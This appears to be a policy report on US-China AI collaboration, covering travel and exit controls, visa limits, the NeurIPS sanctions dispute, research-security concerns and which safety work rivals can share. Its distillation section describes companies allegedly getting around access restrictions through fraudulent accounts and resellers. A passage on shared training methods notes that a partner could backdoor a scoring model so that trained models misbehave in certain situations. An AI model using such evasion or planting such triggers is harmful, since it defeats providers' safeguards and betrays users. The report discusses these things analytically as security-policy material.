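In November 2023 Xi offered to bring 50,000 young Americans to China over five years for exchange and study. That would average 10,000 visitors a year, nearly the level before the pandemic, though the news site Domino Theory wrote that the offer would not automatically change the trend. But students on a two-week school tour of Beijing will not learn to read a ministry's announcement, so a total that includes short tours is a poor measure of how many people are learning that skill.

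Someone who missed a year in Beijing in 2021, at age 20, is now about 25, the age at which think tanks and ministries hire junior analysts. The effect will reach senior posts in the 2030s and 2040s. Kennedy and Wang could organise their visits during the pandemic because they had known each other for 28 years, and very few Americans in their twenties have begun such a friendship.

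## How entry, exit and conference rules have tightened since 2023

In January 2023, China ended quarantine for arrivals, the last rule that kept almost everyone from crossing its border. Governments have since added rules that stop particular people, such as a chip executive's husband or a doctoral student from a university with military ties. Some of these rules are published law. People learn of others from an employer or a private warning from an official, and outsiders know of them only because someone spoke to a journalist.

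### Chinese limits on travel by AI staff

For years, Beijing has controlled foreign travel by nuclear scientists, executives of state companies and prominent university researchers. Staff at private AI companies faced few such limits until 2025. That March, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report.

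The officials issued no formal ban. They reportedly feared that a traveller might reveal how far Chinese technology had advanced, or that the United States might detain one as a bargaining chip. There was a precedent for this second fear in December 2018, when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of American prosecutors. Trump said he might intervene in her case if it helped him get a trade deal.

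DeepSeek's staff began handing in their passports at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the controls had spread. People doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). The controls covered startup founders, researchers and executives, but it was unclear whether seniority or the type of work decided who needed approval.

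An engineer whose employer holds her passport needs permission to accept an invitation abroad, and she may prefer not to ask. The Next Web calls the surrender of passports an informal exit ban without judicial review. That is too strong for people who apply and get permission, and nobody has published how often the authorities refuse.

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need Beijing's approval to travel, even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). Officials had told several people about the requirement and planned to add more over time. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

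The policy is meant to keep know-how from flowing to the United States. Executives are presumably more likely to return if their families stay behind. The policy could backfire, because ambitious engineers may leave early in their careers, before anyone thinks them important enough to restrict.

### The Manus founders

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its founders are Chinese, but the company moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Chinese authorities said they would review the deal because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026).

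In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, who were both living in Singapore, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then barred them from leaving China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that they could still travel within the country.

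Unnamed people gave this account to the Financial Times. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter (Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026)). In April the government ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

Chinese authorities routinely stop people under investigation from leaving the country, not only those who work in AI. The case may still discourage contact, because Xiao and Ji had already moved abroad and lost their freedom to travel by attending a meeting. A Chinese engineer in California invited by old colleagues to a workshop in Beijing, for example, now has a reason to join by video.

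### The regulation of September 2026

China has put some of its exit controls into clearer law. Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order 841, a 19-article regulation published on 31 July 2026 (Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026)). It took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lists grounds for barring Chinese citizens from leaving the country, according to the bilingual text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

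| Ground | Who decides | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A central government department, or the person's home province | Six months to three years after returning to China |
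| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central department | No set length |

The technology ground matters most for AI researchers, and it is the only one without a time limit. Its wording is also broad. Officials questioned the Manus founders about investment rules, which could count as "other regulations" under Article 4. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, thinks the article gives a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus.

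Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for it and how to challenge it. The authority can skip this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. The person might then learn of the ban only at the airport. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, says the definition of national security is now so broad that people could easily lose even these basic protections (ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026)).

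Yang (2026) reports in *New rules to cut overseas travel risks* that Beijing presents the regulation as a response to new problems brought by more open borders. Much of it does deal with other matters, such as travel to dangerous places and dishonest visa agents. The Cyberspace Administration said the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel.

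The text supports that reassurance for most travellers. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out that the regulation does not create a general exit approval system and that nobody may be banned from leaving only because of their job or employer. The law already allowed exit bans on other grounds, and the written notice is an added protection.

The travel approvals Bloomberg described therefore do not come from this regulation. Song and Guan distinguish an exit ban, which border officers enforce, from an employer's approval procedures and custody of passports, which have a different legal basis. An AI researcher may therefore be legally free to leave but unable to travel because her employer withholds approval or keeps her passport. Even if her employer gives permission, another authority can still impose an exit ban.

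The same lawyers advise companies to check whether a conversation abroad could count as exporting controlled technology and, before a trip, to set clear limits on what staff may discuss. A careful employer could follow this advice by giving its engineers a script or sending less knowledgeable staff instead.

Outbound investment rules in force since 1 July 2026 restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad or training people across borders in connection with prohibited exports (Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*). In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the core technology of models trained on data the state classes as important, if those models have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export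 curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)).

The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, goals that Western safety researchers share. Research already in the public domain would be exempt. But deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export, so a Chinese company that wanted foreign colleagues to test an unreleased model might need a licence first. Companies already have to register such exports while the ministry works on the final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

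### Easier entry to China

China has meanwhile made it much easier for foreigners to visit. In December 2023 it began admitting French, German, Italian, Dutch and Spanish citizens without a visa. By May 2026 it offered visa-free entry to citizens of 50 countries without requiring the same in return, and had mutual visa-free arrangements with 29 (The Star's *Beijing leads way in improving entry policies as visa-free travel burgeons* (2026)). The 50 include Britain and most of the EU but not the United States, whose citizens can stay for up to ten days without a visa if they are travelling on to a third country.

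In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers. Unlike most work visas, it does not require a Chinese employer to sponsor the applicant.

A short visit is enough for a conference or a round of Track 2 talks, but people who come for longer still need permission. The National Immigration Administration's *Announcement on Implementing 10 New Measures to Support the Expansion of Opening-up* (2025) allows travellers in visa-free transit to do business or see family, but requires them to get a visa in advance to work, study or report news.

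Under Order 841, foreigners who give false information in a visa application or at the border can lose the right to enter China for one to five years. Immigration officers may ask for documents and electronic data to check a person's reasons for travelling. These rules should not trouble an honest visitor. However, a Chinese university that writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy, which may make hosts more cautious about inviting foreigners.

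Easier entry to China is valuable if Westerners gain more from such visits than Chinese experts do, as Kennedy's and Wang's trips suggested. It also lets Beijing decide where the two sides meet. A Chinese engineer can have dinner with a German colleague in Shanghai without asking for her passport back, but she probably can't visit the colleague in Germany.

### American limits on students, visitors and joint research

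Trump's 2020 visa limits on some Chinese graduate students and researchers are still in force. They apply to people with ties to institutions that take part in military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian bodies and the armed forces. According to InfoCom, Washington's reasons are technology transfer and intellectual property theft.

Policy has swung widely since then. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would aggressively revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. The Party has about 100 million members, so a large number of students have some connection to it. Within weeks Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000, more than twice the number then enrolled. Prospective doctoral students have little reason to rely on either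 statement when deciding where to spend five years.

A US visa doesn't guarantee entry. In January 2024 Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said border officers were turning back dozens of Chinese students every month, some after many hours of questioning. The State Department replied that the numbers had been stable and that officers refused fewer than one Chinese student in a thousand. Both claims could be true, because one in a thousand of the roughly 280,000 Chinese students then in the country would be about 280 people. Stories about these cases can frighten many more students than officers turn back.

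State governments have added their own rules. A 2023 Florida law requires public universities to get state approval for most partnerships with Chinese institutions. In November 2024, the governor of Texas banned state employees, including public university staff, from traveling to China for work. A University of Texas professor therefore can't attend a safety workshop in Beijing as part of her job, even if the federal government supports the trip.

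The US government has also narrowed its support for joint research. In December 2024 the US and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to deny federal research money to scientists who had recently worked with any of a wide range of Chinese institutions, but Congress dropped the measure from the final defence bill.

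In July 2026, China objected after the Pentagon added Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and others to a list of foreign institutions that it accuses of problematic activities. The additions brought the list to 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). The listing does not forbid Americans to work with these universities, but the Pentagon considers such ties when it decides which research to fund. American scientists who want Pentagon money therefore have a strong reason to avoid them.

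The Pentagon said it was trying to stop unauthorised technology transfers. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of overstretching national security, and Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said the list now included universities not traditionally associated with defence. Zhou's description fits Fudan better than Shanghai Jiao Tong, which does a good deal of defence research. Shanghai Jiao Tong was also one of the four largest contributors to the 2026 ICLR conference, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), so an American who follows the list gives up access to one of the biggest groups of AI researchers in China.

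American researchers are often more cautious than the rules require. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China (2026) that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. These are two people's impressions, and the lack of applicants may be partly because more Chinese graduates now have good jobs at home, but both accounts resemble the response to the China Initiative.

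### German visas and a conference in Bremen

European governments have mostly left decisions about research partners to universities. In a May 2024 recommendation on research security, the EU's member states advised institutions to assess the risks of working with foreign partners but did not ban any.

Chinese researchers can find it harder to enter Europe than to work with Europeans. IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, met in Bremen in August 2026. Researchers in China submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, and the organisers accepted 541 of them. China also had the most registrations, with 669 to Germany's 667. But Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants than that in the conference halls (*IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, 2026). An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, attributed much of the shortfall to strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou.

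Nobody has published the number of refusals, and the registrations may not reflect how many people planned to come. Conferences usually require an author to register for each accepted paper, and there were not many more registrations (669) than papers (541). Even so, an AI researcher from Guangzhou may be unable to get a visa for Bremen, although a German colleague can visit Guangzhou without one. The organisers are considering special arrangements for Chinese participants when IJCAI meets in Kyoto in 2027.

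### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

The California foundation that runs NeurIPS published its 2026 conference handbook on 23 March 2026. For the first time, the handbook explicitly made submissions subject to American sanctions (Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026)). The foundation wrote that it could not provide services, including peer review and publication, to anyone representing a sanctioned organisation.

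American sanctions lists differ greatly in severity. The handbook's text referred to Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), with whom Americans may do almost no business, but its link led to a Treasury search tool that also covers milder lists. Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and several Chinese companies that develop facial recognition appear in the tool because Americans may not invest in them. That restriction is unrelated to reviewing their papers. Huawei had sponsored the conference in the past, as The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) notes.

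Chinese scientific bodies responded within days, in the order that Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026) gives:

- On 25 March the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers not to review for NeurIPS or send it papers. It threatened to take the conference off its list of recommended venues, which Chinese universities use in deciding promotions.
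- On 26 March the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott, and the China Society of Image and Graphics condemned the rule.
- On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped funding travel to NeurIPS 2026. In CAST's *Statement* (2026), it added that papers accepted there would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for its own project funding.

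Some researchers outside China joined them. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers even though the rule did not affect her or her university, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

The NeurIPS organisers apologised on 27 March, blaming a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and saying they had never intended to go beyond what the law required. The apology is still on the page for NeurIPS's *2026 Conference*. They replaced the link and clarified the text. Under NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the conference still rejects papers from SDNs and their affiliates but considers those from organisations on the milder lists, so Huawei and the others could submit again.

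The belief that NeurIPS had set out to exclude Chinese companies was probably mistaken. The text had named only SDNs from the start, and the organisers reversed the wider ban in four days, though the boycott gave them a strong reason to hurry. But the underlying worry was justified, because Washington could move Huawei to the SDN list at any time. An American foundation must obey American sanctions wherever its conference meets, including Sydney, where NeurIPS is holding its main conference this year.

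CAST kept the measures it had taken in response to the lawyers' mistake, even after the correction. In April a Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit to NeurIPS because they feared that a paper there would look politically incorrect and hurt their careers. Organisers of Chinese conferences were discussing with CAST and other national bodies how to compete better.

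The boycott may turn out weaker than it sounded. The China Computer Federation had recently moved IJCAI from its top category to the second, yet Chinese authors still supplied most of the papers submitted to the Bremen conference. ICLR met in Rio de Janeiro a month after the dispute, with 1,804 participants from China, second only to the 2,375 from the United States, according to ICLR (2026). That turnout is limited evidence, because the boycott targeted only NeurIPS and authors had submitted their ICLR papers months before it began. Chinese participation in NeurIPS, which opens on 6 December 2026, will be a better test.

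### How these limits differ from the pandemic's

Unlike the pandemic closure, which stopped nearly everyone, the newer rules stop a small number of people who know a great deal. Chinese border officers handled an average of 2.26 million crossings a day during the May 2026 holiday, 3.5% more than a year earlier. That figure would not noticeably change if Beijing required approval for every senior AI researcher in the country to travel. Yet a few hundred of those researchers may know more about the strongest Chinese models, and about what worries the engineers who build them, than all the other travellers combined.

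The limits also affect which people can still meet. If the Chinese authorities mainly approve people they trust to keep to the official position, foreigners will learn less from those who come and may discount even their sincere remarks. American rules have a similar effect when the scholars with the most Chinese contacts risk the most by using them.

In 2021 everyone knew that pandemic travel restrictions were keeping Chinese scientists from workshops. In 2026, an American host whose invitation goes unanswered can't tell whether the guest has lost interest, failed to get a visa or decided not to ask for a passport. The guest may not be free to explain, and the host may take the silence for hostility.

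Unlike a quarantine, a rule against meeting is also a sign of distrust, and people on the other side will draw conclusions from it. They should do so cautiously, because the rule is much stronger evidence of how afraid a government is than of what it wants. A government that wanted to cooperate on safety might still guard its best engineers and most valuable models, out of fear that its rival would take them. Suppose that 90% of hostile governments and 80% of well-meaning ones would restrict travel in this way. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the other government was hostile should then raise that estimate to only 53%.

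### What nobody has measured

China has not published how many AI researchers need approval to travel, how many ask for it, or how many get it. Reports of these controls rely on unnamed sources, and most trace back to a single news agency, so they are better evidence that the controls exist than of how widely they apply. The American and German governments do not publish visa refusals by research field, which would show whether AI researchers are refused more often than researchers in other fields. No study has yet estimated how any of these rules has affected joint research or trust, and nobody has shown how much technology leakage they have prevented.

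The extension of Chinese travel controls to private companies could make a good natural experiment. University researchers in sensitive fields already needed permission to travel, while most company researchers did not until 2025 or 2026. Conference organisers know which authors attended in person and which presented online or sent a co-author. If attendance abroad fell among authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek after the new controls but held steady among those from Chinese universities, the controls would be the likely cause. German or American visa policy could hardly explain the difference, unless consulates had also begun to treat company staff more harshly.

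## What collaboration can give away

Both governments restrict travel and joint research partly because they fear what their own people might give away. An American who trusts a Chinese scientist completely could still have this fear and oppose a joint project. A program that finds tumours in a scan can share most of its design with one that finds faces in a crowd. A scientist in Shanghai may care only about the tumours, but China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so she might be unable to refuse if an official asked for the code.

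The losses are also hard to reverse. Nobody can take back a training method once a rival's armed forces have learned it, whereas two governments that postpone a joint project can still start it the next year.

Joint work can also provide cover for recruitment. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, collects Chinese government directives on this subject. One encourages Chinese scholars abroad to accept research commissions from Chinese organisations, use foreign laboratories to support technology development at home, and file patents in China for discoveries they make at foreign institutions. Many countries court their emigrant scientists, but encouraging them to patent a foreign laboratory's discoveries at home goes well beyond keeping in touch. The directive does not show how many people followed it.

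The committee's example is a Duke University laboratory that built a prototype "invisibility cloak" in 2006 to hide objects from microwaves. A Chinese doctoral student encouraged the laboratory to work with one in China, and his professors agreed. The student allegedly passed proprietary research to China without their knowledge. Prosecutors never charged him, but in 2018 Chinese state media reported mass production of related materials for stealth uses.

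### Papers written with military-linked institutions

The House Select Committee on China looked for papers published from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese partners. It found about 1,400, on subjects including AI, semiconductors and hypersonic flight. More than 700 involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry, and some involved organisations that take part in mass surveillance. *Investigation Reveals Energy Department Collaborated with China's Military on Research* (2025), which the committee published in December, makes a similar complaint about research that the Energy Department funded.

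Some of the individual cases are more worrying than the totals. Americans worked on hypersonics with one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities with close military ties. Others studied nitrogen with a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, work that allegedly contributed to more powerful explosives and to nuclear weapons development. The committee obtained a document, attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, that credits an American professor's 12-year partnership with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons. If the document is genuine, a Chinese state body saw military value in the partnership, though it may have exaggerated the professor's contribution.

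Some Pentagon officials say fundamental research should stay open if it is neither classified nor subject to export controls. The committee answers that this openness lets China target useful work, and that China does not reciprocate, since it has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers. Beijing has said in the past that scientific cooperation benefits both countries, according to The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*.

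The number of joint papers is a poor measure of the danger and can overstate or understate it. The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), put the funding behind the 1,400 papers at more than $2.5 billion. That is about $1.8 million per paper, far more than most papers cost. The total probably includes the full value of the roughly 300 grants involved, much of which would have paid for work with no Chinese partner.

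The share of papers with a military link also depends heavily on how that link is defined. In 2024 the same committee counted over 8,800 Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors, according to NTD's *China Exploits US-Funded Research to Boost Military, Report Says*. It put just over 2,000 of them, less than a quarter, in a narrower group with more direct ties. A year later its share was just over half. Americans may have worked more with military partners in the meantime, but the committee may just as easily have used a broader definition.

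MERICS found military-linked co-authors on 44% of joint European-Chinese AI papers. Even if that figure is correct, it needs to be compared with the share of Chinese research that military-linked institutions produce. If they produce about half of China's research in these fields, Western scientists who paid no attention to military ties would have a military-linked partner about half the time. The figure would then reflect carelessness and would not show that the Chinese armed forces had sought these scientists out. The Western co-authors may also have learned as much as the Chinese ones.

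On the other hand, a count of papers leaves out unwritten know-how. The partner in the nitrogen research belonged to a mainly civilian academy, so a count limited to military universities would have missed that collaboration. Scientists under scrutiny can also leave an awkward affiliation or grant off a paper, which lowers the count even though they are still collaborating.

Experts could learn more by reading a random sample of the papers and judging what each Chinese partner gained beyond the published text. If the work on only 1% of the 700 papers gave a Chinese partner something of military value, those seven cases could matter more than all the others together.

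### Theft and distillation

The clearest cases of AI theft have been at companies. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. He had copied files about the chips and software that Google uses to train its models, the kind of know-how that security officials most want to protect. He had access to the files because he worked at Google, so a ban on joint papers would not have stopped him. A ban on employing Chinese citizens would deprive American laboratories of many of their best researchers.

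NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026) says that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, after The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed China had recruited a woman close to him as a spy. NPR had not confirmed the allegation, which it said Beijing called baseless. Nvidia reinstated Huang later that month, and its board said his return posed no risk to national security, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

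The largest dispute of 2026 was over distillation, in which a developer sends a strong AI model many thousands of questions and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. In June, it accused Alibaba of a larger effort, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026).

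| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |

Anthropic said it had identified the first three companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI gave Congress a similar account, saying that DeepSeek's staff had got around its access restrictions. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

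The US government made the accusation official on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. The agencies said the distillation had been going on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that they also called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

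China's commerce ministry replied the next day, calling the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral method that companies use everywhere. It said that American companies also distil Chinese models, and that Washington was using its security agencies to protect a few companies' monopoly, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). In October the United States sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets and told civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry condemned both measures but asked Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue.

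The ministry was right that distillation is common. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, notes that it is also generally legal. The charge of a double standard is weaker, because DeepSeek publishes R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, while Anthropic's terms forbid it and the accounts were allegedly fake.

The denial that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale is hard to believe. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found companies and universities openly describing how they use American models to produce training data. Chinese officials took a softer line than the ministry at a private meeting in Chengdu in July, where they told American officials that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no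 firm commitment.

How much Chinese companies have gained from distillation is much less certain. Anthropic, a competitor, published totals but not the account records behind them. In July, American officials claimed that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model through distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and some praised the model's technical innovations. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies gained either. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to teach smaller models some of R1's reasoning, so millions of exchanges could teach a great deal, but distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

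Distillation does not require a joint paper, an exchange student or a workshop, so closing those channels would not stop it. The dispute over distillation does give Americans a reason to doubt that Chinese companies would keep other promises. It is weaker evidence about how the Chinese government would treat an agreement it had signed itself.

### What China fears losing

Chinese officials also fear losing know-how, and some of their fears are well founded. Many Chinese-educated AI researchers work in the United States, and Beijing's travel approvals and proposed export controls on AI are attempts to prevent further losses.

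Canada's arrest of Huawei's finance chief in 2018 gave Chinese executives a reason to fear detention abroad, and the distillation dispute has added another. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. Axios reports that the White House plans to share its intelligence on distillation with American AI companies. A Moonshot engineer invited to a safety workshop in California might reasonably wonder whether they would be detained on arrival.

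Talks can also be a way to collect intelligence. An American scientist might ask a Chinese researcher which dangerous abilities her company has found when testing its models, because the answer would show how seriously the company takes safety. An intelligence officer would ask the same question to find out how advanced the models are. The Chinese researcher cannot know where her answer will end up, particularly if the American used to work for the government and still briefs former colleagues. Western participants have the same problem with hosts who are close to the Chinese state.

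Chinese officials are also suspicious of American chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in chips sold abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China summons Nvidia over H20 chip security after US trade deal talks*. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The summons also gave Beijing leverage in trade talks and helped Chinese chipmakers, but American lawmakers had in fact proposed the tracking features. Chip-based verification would have to overcome this suspicion.

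### Which safety research is safer to share

Rules on research security usually ask who the partner is. Bucknall and colleagues ask instead what the two sides would be working on. They name four ways in which joint research on AI safety could harm a country that takes part:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than anyone else.
- It could expose other secrets. To estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do, for example, researchers may need to know the weak points of a country's power grid.
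- It could give a hostile partner an opening to plant a back door in shared software or misuse shared computers.

They then rate these risks for four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used. Protocols are written procedures, such as the steps a company should take before it releases a model. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers, and evaluations are tests of what models can do.

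| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Special help to the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

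Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to collaborate on. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification confirms a claim a developer has already made, so it need not reveal anything new about a model. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its hardware and security.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements. No risk in the table is rated above moderate, perhaps because the researchers chose areas where people had already proposed or begun cooperation. They left out most work on how to train safer models, where the risks are probably greater. Several of them belong to organisations that promote international cooperation on AI, and a panel of counterintelligence officers might have given higher ratings. But the order of the four areas seems sound, because it follows from how much each partner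 has to reveal.

### A shared protocol for testing models

Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Suppose the two countries went further and agreed that every company must test whether its strongest models can help people make biological weapons.

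Western and Chinese researchers and policymakers could safely agree on much of the testing procedure, such as which models to test, when to test them, and who must hear about a failure. The test questions are more sensitive, because good questions about biological weapons contain expert knowledge, and a developer who wanted a dangerous model could use a model's scores on them to measure progress.

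Elicitation methods, which get the best possible performance out of a model during a test, are also hard to share safely. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A tester who explains how to reveal a model's hidden abilities may therefore also be showing others how to build a better product or weapon.

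The two governments could agree on a testing procedure and keep the questions and elicitation methods secret. But then each would have to trust that the other's tests were hard enough. They could reduce this problem by running identical tests on less sensitive faults, such as false or biased answers, and comparing results. Early experiments also suggest that evaluators can test a model in a secure computing environment that keeps the test data private.

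Signing a protocol that gives nothing away would also be weak evidence of good intentions, since a government without them could sign just as easily. A government would give better evidence later if a model from one of its companies failed a test and it visibly held back a product that could have earned billions.

### A method that makes models safer and more capable

The risks are greater if researchers from both countries work together on training methods. In one of the best-known methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers they will prefer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. This can teach a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe, but it also makes the model much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported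 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size without this training.

RLHF is now public knowledge, so the security question is about improvements to it. A joint project to improve it would carry all four risks that Bucknall and colleagues name. Models everywhere could become more capable. China might gain more than the United States, because a method that gets more out of a small model helps most in a country short of chips. The partners would probably have to discuss unpublished failures of their own models. One of them could tamper with the scoring model so that every model trained with it behaved badly in certain situations.

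The method works whoever chooses the preferences. A government could have developers train a model to avoid questions about dissidents, much as they train one to refuse requests for bomb recipes. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for training and to write censored alternatives to politically sensitive questions.

Cold War history offers a more hopeful precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The comparison with AI is limited because the lock did not make Soviet warheads more powerful, whereas a better way of making AI follow instructions would improve military systems as well as civilian ones.

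Critics of collaboration are right that nobody can cleanly separate safety research from capability research. This is a good argument against joint work on many training methods, but a much weaker one against agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, since that would teach neither side how to build a better model.

Supporters of collaboration argue that researchers publish their results anyway, which is largely true of finished papers. Chinese companies learned RLHF from published work, and a ban on joint papers would not have kept it from them. But leading companies no longer publish many of their best methods, and a partner in a joint project learns the results months before other readers do, along with details that never reach the paper. Supporters who cite the travel studies as evidence that meetings matter should also accept that meetings can leak information.

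How much leaks depends on what people do together. An evening's talk about what governments fear gives away far less than a year in a shared laboratory. A joint team could publish its code and results as it works, which would remove most of the partner's head start. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools openly and rewarding outsiders who find back doors. Open publication would be a poor solution for tests involving biological weapons, because terrorists could read the results too.

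## What meetings between scientists and experts have achieved

Participants in private talks between Western and Chinese experts credit the talks with successes, including a presidential agreement on nuclear weapons. Nearly all the evidence comes from participants and organisers, so it matters how well other records support their claims.

### How a Track 2 meeting works

Usually a think tank or university in each country agrees to hold a series of meetings, and a private foundation pays. Governments sometimes pay for more official meetings. A Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear strategy began in 2004 and included serving American and Chinese officers in a private capacity. A Pentagon agency provided almost all the money, according to Pacific Forum (2024), the institute that ran the dialogue for most of its duration. In August 2026 the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society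 co-hosted a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing that covered AI among other subjects.

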